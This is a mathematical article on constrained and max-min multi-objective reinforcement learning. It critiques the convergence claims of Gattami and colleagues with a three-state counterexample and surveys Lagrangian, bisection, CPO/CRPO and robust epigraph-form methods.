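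The opponent in a Markov-Bandit game keeps the same objective for the whole run, so the agent needs to know what each action returns on each objective. Gattami and colleagues therefore use a table $Q(s,a,o)$ with one entry for every combination of state, action and objective. When the agent arrives in $s_+$, it first finds the lottery over actions with the highest worst-case return there:

$$\pi(\cdot\mid s_+)=\arg\max_{p}\ \min_o\ \sum_{a'}p(a')\,Q(s_+,a',o).$$

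It then updates the entry for the previous state, with a learning rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q(s,a,o)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o)+\alpha\Bigl(r^o(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_+)\,Q(s_+,a',o)\Bigr).$$

In their two-by-two example, suppose that $Q(1,1)=1$, $Q(2,2)=\tfrac12$ and the other two entries are zero, where the first index is the action and the second is the objective. The best lottery takes action 1 with probability $p$ such that $p=\tfrac12(1-p)$, so $p=\tfrac13$, and its expected return is $\tfrac13$ on both objectives. After one update with $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\alpha=\tfrac13$, the entry for action 1 and objective 2 becomes $\tfrac13\bigl(-1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\bigr)=-\tfrac5{18}$.

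In the first version of the paper, the agent picked a single action in the next state instead of a lottery over actions. Under this rule, neither action is a stable choice in the two-by-two example. If the agent always continued with action 1, the returns would be $(2,-2)$ for action 1 and $(0,0)$ for taking action 2 once, so the rule would favour action 2. Likewise, the rule would favour action 1 if the agent always continued with action 2.

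For the version with lotteries, Gattami and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that the agent can reach every state from every other state under every policy. They also assume that the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$. They claim that, under these conditions, the table converges with probability 1 to a solution $Q^*$ of the corresponding Bellman equation, in which every entry equals its update target on average. They also claim that the maximin policy for $Q^*$ solves the constrained problem from every starting state, if the problem is feasible. They repeat the claim of convergence to optimal policies in the abstract of their 2021 conference paper.

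### The experiments

Gattami and colleagues test the algorithm on two one-state examples and on the queue. In the two-by-two example, the table converges to 1 where the action and objective match and to $-1$ elsewhere, which gives the fair coin. In the three-action example with thresholds of $1/3$, they run 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps each. The largest total error in the three action probabilities settles after about 1,000 steps.

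The rule is correct when there is only one state, so these examples cannot reveal a problem that arises with several. If a policy is a stable choice in the one-state case, then by the minimax theorem some weights on its worst objectives make it a best response for the current step. Every later step has the same rewards, so the same weights make the policy a best response for the whole run, and it solves the game.

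The queue has 6 states, for zero to five waiting customers, and 20 action pairs, from five service probabilities and four arrival probabilities. With three objectives, the table has 360 entries. Each slot pays 5 minus the number of customers waiting, so at $\gamma=0.5$ a queue that stays empty would return 10. Gattami and colleagues set a target for this return, search for the highest feasible target, and run the algorithm for 100,000 iterations at each of six targets. (Their formula puts an upper limit on a cost, but the results fit a lower limit on this reward.)

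At a target of 9.5, all three margins settled above zero after about 60,000 iterations, while at 9.7 they were all negative. The results for 9.575 and 9.6 were unclear, and the paper places the optimum between 9.55 and 9.625. Linear programming with known transition probabilities gives 9.62, which is within this range.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Gattami and colleagues estimated returns from 10,000 simulated runs and say the estimates are accurate to about 0.1 with 99% confidence. The game value is at most $9.62-9.5=0.12$ at the easiest target and at least $9.62-9.7=-0.08$ at the hardest. The margins that decide feasibility are therefore about the size of the sampling error, although repeated evaluations reduce the effect of noise.

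The queue is also close to a one-state problem. It must start empty, since starting with one customer would limit the return to $4+5=9$. Any policy that reaches 9.5 has a discounted average queue length of at most $(1-\gamma)(10-9.5)=0.25$. The queue is therefore empty for at least three quarters of discounted time, so choices in the other states have little effect on the result.

### A counterexample with three states

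A process with more balanced states shows what can go wrong. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result. State $s_0$ pays nothing and leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. Both lead back to $s_0$, and the agent chooses between two actions in each:

| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_1$ | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| State $s_2$ | (0, 4) | (1, 1) |

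The pairs are rewards on the two objectives before subtracting the thresholds. Let $\gamma=1/2$ and start in $s_0$. If the agent earns $r_1$ on some objective at $s_1$ and $r_2$ at $s_2$, its return $V$ on that objective satisfies $V=\tfrac14(r_1+r_2)+\tfrac14V$, so $V=(r_1+r_2)/3$. Always taking $a$ returns $4/3$ on both objectives, and always taking $b$ returns $2/3$. No policy can raise the smaller of the two returns above $4/3$, because they add up to at most $8/3$.

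The state-by-state rule nevertheless chooses $b$ in both states. Let $x$ and $y$ be the returns from $s_0$ on objectives 1 and 2. In $s_1$, taking $a$ with probability $p$ returns

$$1+3p+\tfrac x2\quad\text{on objective 1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-p+\tfrac y2\quad\text{on objective 2}.$$

If $x\ge y$, objective 2 is the worse one and taking $a$ lowers it further, so $p=0$. If $x<y$, the agent raises $p$ until the returns are equal, which happens at $p=(y-x)/8$. In $s_2$ the objectives swap roles, so the probability $q$ of taking $a$ is zero if $y\ge x$ and $(x-y)/8$ otherwise.

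Suppose the policy is stable, so that $x$ and $y$ are its own returns, $x=(2+3p-q)/3$ and $y=(2-p+3q)/3$. Then $x-y=\tfrac43(p-q)$. If $x>y$, the rule sets $p=0$ and makes $q$ positive, which gives $x<y$, a contradiction. The case $x<y$ fails in the same way. So $x=y$ and $p=q=0$, and "always $b$" is the only fixed point. Exact updates also lead to this policy. If $x$ exceeds $y$ by $d\le8$, the rule removes the gap in $s_2$ and halves it in $s_1$. Discounting and averaging the two states then leave a gap of $d/8$ in $s_0$.

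If both thresholds are 1, the rule finds a worst margin of $-1/3$, so a designer who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the problem is infeasible, when the game value is $+1/3$. Subtracting equal thresholds lowers both returns equally, so it doesn't change the rule's choices. The requirement to meet the constraints from every starting state can't explain the failure either, because tossing a fair coin between $a$ and $b$ in both $s_1$ and $s_2$ meets both thresholds from all three states. The returns are exactly $(1,1)$ from $s_0$, $(3,1)$ from $s_1$ and $(1,3)$ from $s_2$.

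The rule is too cautious because it takes the worst objective separately in each state. That is objective 2 in $s_1$ and objective 1 in $s_2$, but the opponent in a Markov-Bandit game has to pick one objective for both states. Here the rule solves an ordinary Markov game, in which the opponent may choose again in each state and "always $b$" is the best policy.

In *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*, Altman, Sarkar and Solan (2007) solve Markov games of this kind, where one player controls the transitions and the other affects only the payoffs. They use linear programming with a fixed starting distribution. Their program can represent the game as a matrix, with one player's deterministic stationary policies as rows and the other's as columns. In the example, the opponent would have four such policies for $s_1$ and $s_2$, while the Markov-Bandit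 opponent has only the two that choose the same objective in both states.

### Where the convergence proof fails

The counterexample shows that the Bellman equation can have the wrong solution, and the preprint's proof that the table converges to a solution also has gaps. Gattami and colleagues try to show that each update reduces the largest expected error in the table by at least a factor of $\gamma$. For an entry with objective $o$, they need to compare the next state's return on $o$ under the current policy and under the limiting policy $\pi^*$. Instead, they replace $o$ with whichever objective is worst in the next state. That objective can differ between possible next states, so the opponent in the proof can switch objectives.

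In general, $\pi^*$ is a best response only to a mixture of objectives, but a later step in the proof assumes it is a best response to the single objective on which it does worst. In the two-by-two example, the fair coin returns zero on both objectives, so they tie for worst. "Always action 1" does better on objective 1, so the inequality used in the proof is false even in this case, where the algorithm works.

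The error bound itself can fail, so a more careful derivation wouldn't prove it. Suppose that in some state, action 1 has entries $(1,1)$ and action 2 has entries $(1+\varepsilon,5)$, for a small $\varepsilon > 0$. The maximin choice is action 2, which returns 5 on objective 2. If the estimate for action 2 drops to $(1-\varepsilon,5)$, the choice becomes action 1, which returns 1 on objective 2. A change of $2\varepsilon$ in the table has changed the next update target for objective 2 by $4\gamma$, but the worst-case return changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. In an ordinary Markov game, the agent needs only the worst-case return from the next state, so the usual proof of convergence works.

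The three-state example satisfies the assumptions of the claim about constrained problems but contradicts its conclusion, so no other proof could establish the claim for this update rule. The example does not affect the equivalence between feasibility and a non-negative game value, because the proof of that equivalence does not use the Bellman equation.

### Why the starting state matters

Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards from the best continuation in each state. With constraints, the best continuation depends on where the run started. In the two-state example of *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the starting distribution determines which policies are feasible, as the first section showed, and so which is best. Let $\mu$ be the probability of starting on the left and $p$ the probability of staying there. With $\gamma=0$ the main return is $1-\mu p$, so for $\mu\ge\tfrac12$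 the best choice is the smallest feasible $p$, which is $(2\mu-1)/\mu$, or $2/3$ at $\mu=3/4$ and $1/3$ at $\mu=0.6$. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses a version of this example to show that constrained problems may have no stationary policy that is optimal from every start.

A policy designed for one starting distribution may perform poorly or violate the constraint under another. At $\mu=0.6$, the policy $p=2/3$ still satisfies the constraint but returns 0.6, while the optimum is 0.8. At $\mu=0.9$, it violates the constraint, which then requires $p\ge8/9$. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) measures the lost return as regret, the gap between the policy's return and the optimal return for the new distribution. It considers only starting distributions for which the policy remains feasible.

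The best policy in the max-min game also depends on the start state. In the three-state example, a run that starts in $s_1$ makes the choice there first, so objective 1 can get an early advantage. "Always $a$" then returns $14/3$ on objective 1 but only $2/3$ on objective 2. The best stationary policy for this start takes $a$ with probability $1/7$ in $s_1$ and always in $s_2$, which returns $5/3$ on both objectives. An agent that starts in $s_0$ should instead always take $a$ in $s_1$, because it was equally likely to go to $s_2$ and collect the reward on objective 2 there.

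In 1996 Haviv used a similar conflict to argue that constrained problems violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. In his example, an agent that starts in state $x$ and passes through state $y$ has only one feasible policy, but this policy is not optimal for an agent that starts in $y$. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) answers that the rest of the plan is still optimal, but for a problem with a modified constraint.

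The three-state example shows how the constraint changes. With thresholds of 1 at $s_0$, the returns from $s_1$ and $s_2$ on each objective must add up to at least 4, because $s_0$ returns a quarter of their sum. If the agent always takes $a$, the return from $s_2$ is $2/3$ on objective 1 and $14/3$ on objective 2, so the thresholds at $s_1$ are $10/3$ and $-2/3$. Always taking $a$ meets them, with returns of $14/3$ and $2/3$ from $s_1$. Taking $b$ once at $s_1$ and $a$ from then on would return $5/3$ on both objectives. That would satisfy thresholds of 1 for a run that starts in $s_1$, but it falls short of the $10/3$ required on objective 1 when the run starts in $s_0$.

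Dynamic programming can work with such modified thresholds. McMahan's algorithms do this by tracking the remaining demands or budgets, which makes the state larger because the agent has to know which thresholds apply on each branch. The Q-table of Gattami and colleagues doesn't store that information, so their agent applies the same test in every state, regardless of how it got there.

### Fixed weights inside, a search over weights outside

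Dynamic programming works again if the weights on the objectives are the same in every state. There is then only one combined reward, and a best response to it is optimal from every start. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an inner calculation for fixed weights and an outer search for the best weights. Let $v_w(s)$ be the highest combined return from state $s$ under weights $w$. The outer problem is

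$$\min_w\ L(w),\qquad L(w)=\sum_s\beta(s)\,v_w(s),$$

where $\beta$ is the starting distribution, which affects only the choice of weights. The minimum equals the game value, by the minimax argument given earlier. Written as a linear program, this problem uses the inequalities that verify an infeasibility certificate, with the weights as additional unknowns.

For any fixed policy, the combined return is linear in the weights. $L(w)$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. It is also piecewise linear, because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and one of them is always a best response. Park and colleagues prove convexity by applying the Bellman update repeatedly for two choices of weights and for a weighted average of the two.

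In the three-state example, let $w_1$ be the weight on objective 1. Before subtracting the thresholds,

$$L(w)=\tfrac13\bigl[\max(4w_1,\,1)+\max(4(1-w_1),\,1)\bigr].$$

This equals $4/3$ for every $w_1$ between $1/4$ and $3/4$, and is higher outside that range. Suppose the search starts with all the weight on objective 1. The best response takes $a$ in $s_1$ and $b$ in $s_2$, with returns $(5/3,1/3)$. A gradient step of size $1/2$ subtracts half of these returns from the weights, giving $(1/6,-1/6)$. The nearest valid weights are $(2/3,1/3)$. Under these weights, the best response is "always $a$", which has equal returns on both objectives, so the search stops at the correct solution after one step.

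A learning agent can still use the table $Q(s,a,o)$. In the next state, it should pick the action that maximises $\sum_o w_oQ(s_+,a,o)$ instead of looking for the worst objective. The agent has to keep the weights fixed until the table is accurate enough, and can then adjust them using the returns from the starting distribution. In 2019, Gattami rejected continuous Lagrange multipliers, arguing that learning with them would require an infinite-dimensional optimisation. But an outer search needs a solution only for the current weights, so the agent doesn't have to store one for every possible set of multipliers.

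As in repeated play, the correct weights alone don't determine a policy when the optimal policy has to randomise. Park and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$. Equal weights are optimal, and the optimal policy picks actions 1 and 2 with equal probability, averaging 1.5 per step on each objective.

To break the tie between these two actions, they add the entropy bonus described in the previous section. With a bonus coefficient $\tau$ and equal weights, the first two actions each get a probability of $1/(2+e^{-1/(2\tau)})$, which is 0.498 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.42 at $\tau=0.5$. With the larger bonus, the agent takes the inferior third action about 16% of the time, which reduces the expected reward per step from 1.5 to about 1.42.

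### Exact gradients and added constraints

The 2024 algorithm estimates the slope of $L$ by randomly perturbing the weights, which requires several copies of the neural network and makes the estimate inexact. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) avoid this perturbation in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*. With an entropy bonus, $L$ has a gradient everywhere, and the gradient's component for each objective is the current policy's return on that objective, without the bonus. A step against the gradient therefore shifts weight towards the objectives with the lowest returns, as the opponent does in repeated play.

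The algorithm also adds constraints to the max-min problem, maximising the lowest of several returns while keeping other returns above fixed thresholds. Each threshold has a Lagrange multiplier. The inner loop updates a Q-table until it barely changes, and the outer loop then adjusts the weights and multipliers together. With $A$ actions, the entropy bonus lowers the max-min value by at most $\tau\log A/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 0.04 for $A=2$, $\gamma=1/2$ and $\tau=0.03$.

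The convergence theorem bounds the distance to the optimal weights by one term that shrinks by a constant factor in each round and another that is proportional to the error in the Q-table. It assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with some slack, and that in some state, the vectors of action returns, measured from their average, span every dimension of the reward vector. The second assumption fails in any process with too few actions, although Park and colleagues describe the exceptions as degenerate. Because the vectors average to zero, a state with $A$ actions can span at most $A-1$ dimensions. Three objectives and one constraint therefore need at least five actions in some state, and the three-state example above doesn't satisfy the assumption. Park and colleagues analyze problems without this property separately.

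In small random processes, the algorithm's optimal value was within 0.004 of the linear-programming solution at $\tau=0.03$. The error rose to 0.061 at $\tau=0.1$, where the bonus distorts the problem more, and to about 0.02 at $\tau=0.001$, which the paper attributes to slower convergence.

They then used neural networks on three larger tasks: heating and cooling a building with three groups of rooms, moving a simulated ant robot in two directions, and controlling traffic lights for 16 lanes. The costs were power use, control effort and carbon dioxide emissions, respectively. The table gives the mean cost over five random seeds, followed by the return on the worst objective. The average-reward method maximises the mean of the objectives under the same cost limit, and ARAM, a game-based method from 2025, solves the max-min problem without a cost limit.

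| Task and cost limit | Constrained max-min | Constrained average | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 180 | 178.7; 639.8 | 171.4; 620.9 | 276.9; 664.3 |
| Robot, 50 | 28.3; 92.2 | 47.8; 83.0 | 620.7; 101.3 |
| Traffic, 70,000 | 69,147; −25,229 | 67,887; −27,830 | 88,748; −19,700 |

The constrained max-min method stayed within each limit on average and had a higher worst return than the other constrained method. The comparison favours the max-min method because the other method wasn't trained to raise the worst return. The robot result also shows that the guarantee for tables doesn't fully carry over to neural networks, since the trained policy was not optimal. It used little more than half of its cost limit, while ARAM reached a higher worst return at a higher cost. Randomly choosing ARAM's policy in 3.6% of runs and the constrained policy in the rest would keep the expected cost just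 below 50 and raise the worst return by at least 0.3.

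## Maximising one reward subject to the others

A policy that solves the max-min game meets every constraint whenever that is possible, but it may earn little of a primary reward $r^0$ that has no threshold. Gattami and colleagues turn maximisation back into a feasibility problem by guessing the answer. They pick a target $\delta$ and require $V_0(\pi)\ge\delta$. Shifting this threshold to zero turns the requirement into one more objective, and the game value then depends on the target:

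$$v(\delta)=\max_\pi\min\{V_0(\pi)-\delta,\ V_1(\pi),\dots,V_J(\pi)\}.$$

This value is non-negative exactly when some policy satisfies the constraints and returns at least $\delta$ on the primary reward. The largest such $\delta$, written $\delta^*$, is the constrained optimum.

### Bisection on the target

Raising the target $\delta$ never raises $v(\delta)$, so the agent can find $\delta^*$ by repeatedly halving an interval. If every primary reward lies between 0 and 1, the interval runs from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent first solves the game at $\delta=0$. A negative value there means that no policy meets the constraints. If the value is non-negative, the agent solves the game at the midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new lower end if its value is non-negative; otherwise it becomes the new upper end.

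For an interval of length $L$ and a tolerance $\eta$, this takes $\lceil\log_2(L/\eta)\rceil$ rounds. At $\gamma=0.99$ the interval has length 100, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes 14 rounds. A tolerance ten times smaller adds only three or four rounds. But each round requires solving a whole game, which may take many training runs under repeated play.

A one-state problem from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the method at work. The agent takes the first of two actions with probability $x$, only one step counts, the primary return is $-x$, and the constraint is $x\ge1/2$. The best feasible choice is clearly $x=1/2$, with a return of $-0.5$. In the game, the margins are $-x-\delta$ and $x-\tfrac12$. One falls and the other rises with $x$, so the smaller is largest where they are equal, at $x=\tfrac14-\tfrac\delta2$. The value is

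$$v(\delta)=-\tfrac12\left(\delta+\tfrac12\right).$$

| Target $\delta$ | Maximin $x$ | Game value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

A round often gives more information than the sign of the value. At $\delta=-0.8$ the maximin policy returns $-0.65$, so the lower end of the interval can move straight to $-0.65$. At $\delta=-0.2$, equal weights give every policy a combined return of $-0.15$. Lowering the target by $d$ raises that return by only $d/2$, so the same weights rule out every target above $-0.5$. In general, if the best combined return is $-g$ and the primary objective has weight $w_0>0$, the weights rule out every target above $\delta-g/w_0$.

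### When the solver makes errors

Bisection between $-1$ and $0$ first tests $-0.5$, where the game value is exactly zero. A solver with an error of 0.01 may return $x=0.49$, which violates the constraint even though the target is achievable.

Suppose the solver's policy is always $\varepsilon$-optimal and the agent can measure that policy's worst return exactly. If the agent accepts a target when the worst return is at least $-\varepsilon$, it never rejects an achievable target. Its final policy violates each constraint by at most $\varepsilon$ and has a primary return within $\eta+\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

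If the agent instead accepts only worst returns of at least zero, the final policy is feasible, but the agent may reject some achievable targets. The loss depends on the slack. Let $\sigma$ be the slack of the constraints without the primary reward, and let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible primary returns. Mix an optimal policy with one that meets every constraint by $\sigma$, giving the second policy probability $\zeta$. The mixture meets the constraints by at least $\zeta\sigma$ and loses at most $\zeta R$ of primary return. For a target $d$ below the optimum, choosing $\zeta=d/(\sigma+R)$ makes both margins at least

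$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+R}\,d .$$

The agent therefore accepts every target that is at least $\varepsilon(\sigma+R)/\sigma$ below the optimum. In the one-state problem, $\sigma=1/2$ and $R=1$, so the bound is $3\varepsilon$, while the exact value is $2\varepsilon$. With $R=100$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the bound is about $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$. A solver error of 0.001 could then lower the primary return by up to 10 units, on top of the bisection tolerance.

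### The Lagrangian game

Most algorithms for constrained maximisation don't guess a target. They use the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_0(\pi)+\sum_{j=1}^J\lambda_jV_j(\pi),$$

where the opponent chooses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_j\ge0$ for each constraint. The primary reward keeps a weight of one, and the multipliers have no upper limit. If a policy violates a constraint, the opponent can push $L$ below any number by raising that multiplier. If the policy is feasible, the opponent does best with multipliers of zero, and $L=V_0(\pi)$. An agent that moves first and maximises the worst value of $L$ therefore solves the constrained problem.

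Dividing $L$ by $1+\sum_j\lambda_j$ turns the multipliers into weights that sum to one, with $\lambda_j=w_j/w_0$. In the one-state problem, equal weights correspond to $\lambda=1$. Giving the primary reward zero weight ($w_0=0$) corresponds to infinite multipliers.

If the opponent commits to multipliers first, the agent's best reply gives the dual function $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, which is never below $\delta^*$ because an optimal policy has $L\ge\delta^*$. The duality gap is $\min_\lambda D(\lambda)-\delta^*$. As Gattami and colleagues note, Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap.

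For a finite process with a feasible policy, the certificates from the max-min game give a short proof that there is no duality gap. No policy reaches a target $\delta>\delta^*$, so some weights give every policy a negative combined return. These weights can't have $w_0=0$, since that would mean the constraints alone were infeasible. Dividing by $w_0$ therefore gives multipliers $\lambda$ with $D(\lambda)<\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily close to $\delta^*$, the gap is zero.

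In the one-state problem, the best reply is always $x=0$ or $x=1$, except at a tie, so

$$D(\lambda)=\max\left(-\tfrac\lambda2,\ \tfrac\lambda2-1\right).$$

The dual function's minimum, at $\lambda=1$, is $-1/2$, which equals the constrained optimum. At $\lambda=1$ every $x$ gives the same combined return, so the optimal multiplier doesn't determine the policy.

### How large the multipliers can be

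Slack limits the optimal multipliers. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that meets every constraint by $\sigma>0$, and let $\lambda^*$ minimise $D$. Since $D(\lambda^*)$ is at least the value of $L$ for $\hat\pi$,

$$\delta^*=D(\lambda^*)\ \ge\ V_0(\hat\pi)+\sigma\sum_j\lambda_j^*,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_j\lambda^*_j\ \le\ \frac{\delta^*-V_0(\hat\pi)}{\sigma}\ \le\ \frac R\sigma .$$

In the one-state problem, $\hat\pi$ is the policy $x=1$, which has a slack of $1/2$ and a primary return of $-1$. The first bound is $(-0.5+1)/0.5=1$, which equals the optimal multiplier, while the cruder bound $R/\sigma$ is 2.

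An algorithm can use such a bound to cap the multipliers, but a cap below the optimal multiplier changes the solution. With a cap of 0.8, the agent's best choice is $x=0$, because its primary return is 0.5 higher there than at $x=1/2$, while the penalty for violating the constraint by $1/2$ is at most 0.4.

If the problem is infeasible, the dual function has no minimum. For example, if the threshold in the one-state problem were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the dual function would be $D(\lambda)=\max(-1.2\lambda,\,-1-0.2\lambda)$, which decreases without bound as $\lambda$ grows. An algorithm that raises the multiplier in proportion to the violation would increase it by at least 0.2 times the step size at every update, so the primary reward would matter less and less to the agent.

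A feasible problem with little slack may need large multipliers, so growing multipliers alone don't prove infeasibility. A value of $D(\lambda)$ below the lowest possible primary return proves it, because a feasible policy would keep $D(\lambda)$ at or above that level. Here $D(1)=-1.2$ and the primary return is never below $-1$, so the problem is infeasible. The max-min game on the constraint alone has value $-0.2$, and the policy $x=1$ comes as close to the threshold as possible.

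### Zero gap and neural networks

The proof of zero duality gap assumes that any policy can be used, including mixtures. Suppose the earlier network, which receives the same input at two successive steps and goes right with probability $p$ both times, must maximise $p^2$, the probability of going right twice, while going left twice with probability at least 0.4. The largest permitted $p$ is $1-\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.37$, which gives a primary return of about 0.135. The minimum of the dual function is 0.6, at $\lambda=1$, which no single network of this kind can reach. A lottery can reach it by always going right in 60% of runs and always left in the rest.

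The gap is small if the network is flexible enough. Suppose it can match the returns of every policy to within $\kappa$, where $\kappa<\sigma$. Raise all thresholds by $\kappa$ and let the network imitate the best policy for this stricter problem. The imitation satisfies the original constraints, and its primary return is at least

$$\delta^*-\kappa\Bigl(1+\sum_j\lambda_j^\kappa\Bigr),$$

where $\lambda^\kappa$ are the optimal multipliers of the stricter problem. The best feasible network's return and the network's dual value both lie between this number and $\delta^*$. The multipliers sum to at most $R/(\sigma-\kappa)$, so with $R=100$, $\sigma=1$ and $\kappa=0.001$ the loss is about 0.1. This bound concerns what the network can represent, not what training finds.

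### RCPO and the order of the timescales

Chen Tessler and colleagues introduced RCPO, the multiplier method that Miryoosefi and colleagues compared with ApproPO. RCPO updates the policy in larger steps than the multipliers, so the policy has almost settled on a best response before the multipliers change much. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* objects in general to letting the policy settle first, and the one-state problem shows why.

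While $\lambda$ is below 1, the policy moves to $x=0$. This violates the constraint, so $\lambda$ slowly increases. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the policy moves to $x=1$ and $\lambda$ slowly decreases. With shrinking step sizes, the multiplier approaches 1, but $x$ keeps jumping between 0 and 1.

Szepesvári proposes the opposite order, with the multiplier moving much faster than the policy. The multiplier then grows large whenever $x$ is below $1/2$ and pushes $x$ up. Whenever $x$ is above $1/2$, the multiplier falls towards zero and the primary reward pulls $x$ down. In his simulation, the step sizes at update $k$ were $1/k$ for $x$ and $1/\sqrt k$ for $\lambda$, and $x$ converged to $1/2$. When he swapped the step sizes, only $\lambda$ converged. Even with the faster multiplier, $x$ oscillated and converged slowly. He lists a full convergence proof as an open problem.

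Gattami and colleagues credit Tessler's group with proving that RCPO converges to a feasible policy. Such a proof has to exclude ties like the one at $\lambda=1$, where the policy gradient is zero for every $x$. One way to exclude them is to add an entropy bonus.

### CPO and CRPO

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, solves a small constrained problem at every update. It uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change to that policy would affect each return. It then picks the change that most increases the predicted primary return while keeping the predicted constraint returns above their thresholds and changing the policy by no more than a fixed amount.

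If that amount is 0.1 in the one-state problem, a policy that starts at $x=0.9$ moves to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and stays there. The predictions are exact here because the returns are linear in $x$. With several states, the predictions are accurate only near the current policy, so an update can violate a constraint. CPO's theory bounds the violation for each update, but it doesn't show that the final policy is close to the constrained optimum.

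CRPO, published in 2021, has no multipliers. If the policy violates a constraint, CRPO improves the return on that constraint, and otherwise it improves the primary return, as described in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025). With steps of 0.04, a policy that starts at $x=0.9$ falls to 0.5 and then alternates between 0.46 and 0.5. Half of these later policies are infeasible, so training shouldn't simply return the last one.

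This rule closely resembles Szepesvári's fast multiplier, which is large when the policy violates the constraint and near zero otherwise. It also resembles gradient ascent on the max-min game, where each step improves only the worst objective. For finite processes, CRPO's error provably shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of updates.

Ma and colleagues point out that CRPO doesn't keep track of the best feasible policy it has visited. Their variant, RRPO, adds a target for the primary return, as bisection does. Whenever the current policy meets the constraints and the target within a tolerance, RRPO stores the policy and sets the target to its primary return. Otherwise, it improves a return that is too low. RRPO updates the target during a single training run, whereas bisection solves a separate game for each guess.

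### When the dynamics are uncertain

A policy trained in a simulator may violate its constraints in the real world because the transition probabilities differ. In a robust constrained problem, the designer specifies a set of possible transition models, and each return must reach its threshold under the model that is worst for it. The worst model for the primary return may differ from the worst model for a constraint. If so, the Lagrangian adds returns from different models, and the agent no longer faces an ordinary decision process for fixed multipliers.

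Ma and colleagues show that a duality gap can appear. In state $s_0$, which pays 1 on the primary reward, action $a_0$ stays put. Action $a_1$ stays with an unknown probability $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75 and otherwise leads to $s_1$. State $s_1$ pays 1 on the constraint reward and leads back to $s_0$. A low $p$ is worst for the primary return and a high $p$ is worst for the constraint. If $\gamma=1/2$ and a stationary policy takes $a_1$ with probability $u$, the two worst-case returns are

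$$\frac{16}{8+3u}\quad\text{(primary)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2u}{8+u}\quad\text{(constraint)}.$$

The paper's numerical illustration sets the threshold at 1, which is infeasible because the constraint return never exceeds $2/9$. The example works with a threshold of 0.1, where the best stationary policy has $u=8/19$ and a primary return of 1.727, while the minimum of the dual function is 1.755.

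A mixed policy closes this gap. If the agent draws "always $a_1$" with probability 0.45 and "always $a_0$" otherwise, its worst-case constraint return is $0.45\cdot\tfrac29=0.1$ and its worst-case primary return is 1.755. If the model were known, some stationary policy would have the same returns as this mixture, but when the model is uncertain, a stationary policy that matches the mixture at one value of $p$ does not match it at another.

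### The epigraph form

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to avoid the Lagrangian. Suppose a small change to the policy improves the primary return under its worst model but lowers the constraint return under a different model. The two gradients can cancel in the sum, and training stops at a poor policy. The paper constructs such examples for every discount factor. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the poor policy's Lagrangian cost exceeds the minimum by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 1.7, while a single cost function can total at most 10.

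EpiRC-PGS therefore uses the epigraph form, which treats a primary cost above a target as another constraint violation and finds the smallest target for which the largest violation is at most zero. For rewards, this is bisection on $\delta$ with a max-min game in every round. Like the feasibility test, it needs no duality. EpiRC-PGS solves each game by projected gradient descent. At each step, it finds the worst combination of objective and model, takes a step against the gradient for that combination alone, and moves to the nearest valid policy.

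The experiments used random processes with five constraints and ten random seeds. EpiRC-PGS quickly found feasible policies with low costs in three settings: five possible models, a continuous set of models around a known one, and a single known model. The Lagrangian method found no feasible policy with the continuous set, and averaging its action probabilities failed with the five models. With a single model, averaging the Lagrangian method's occupancy measures came close to the optimum, but averaging its action probabilities did not.

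### An erratum and a hardness result

The 2024 paper also claimed that the max-min objective has no bad local optima, but an erratum has since withdrawn the claim. When two combinations tie for worst, their gradients may point in opposite directions, so a step that improves one makes the other worse. The proof didn't cover the case where nonzero gradients average to zero, as $-1$ and $1$ do in the erratum's example. Choosing one gradient at a time thus doesn't remove the conflict that also affects the Lagrangian.

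*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two transition models. At $\gamma=0.9$, always choosing the first action has a worst-case cost of only 0.1. Always choosing the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to this policy raises that cost. If training starts at this policy with a small enough step size $\eta$, no action probability ever moves by more than $3\eta$. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also proves that robust problems can have strict local minima that are not optimal.

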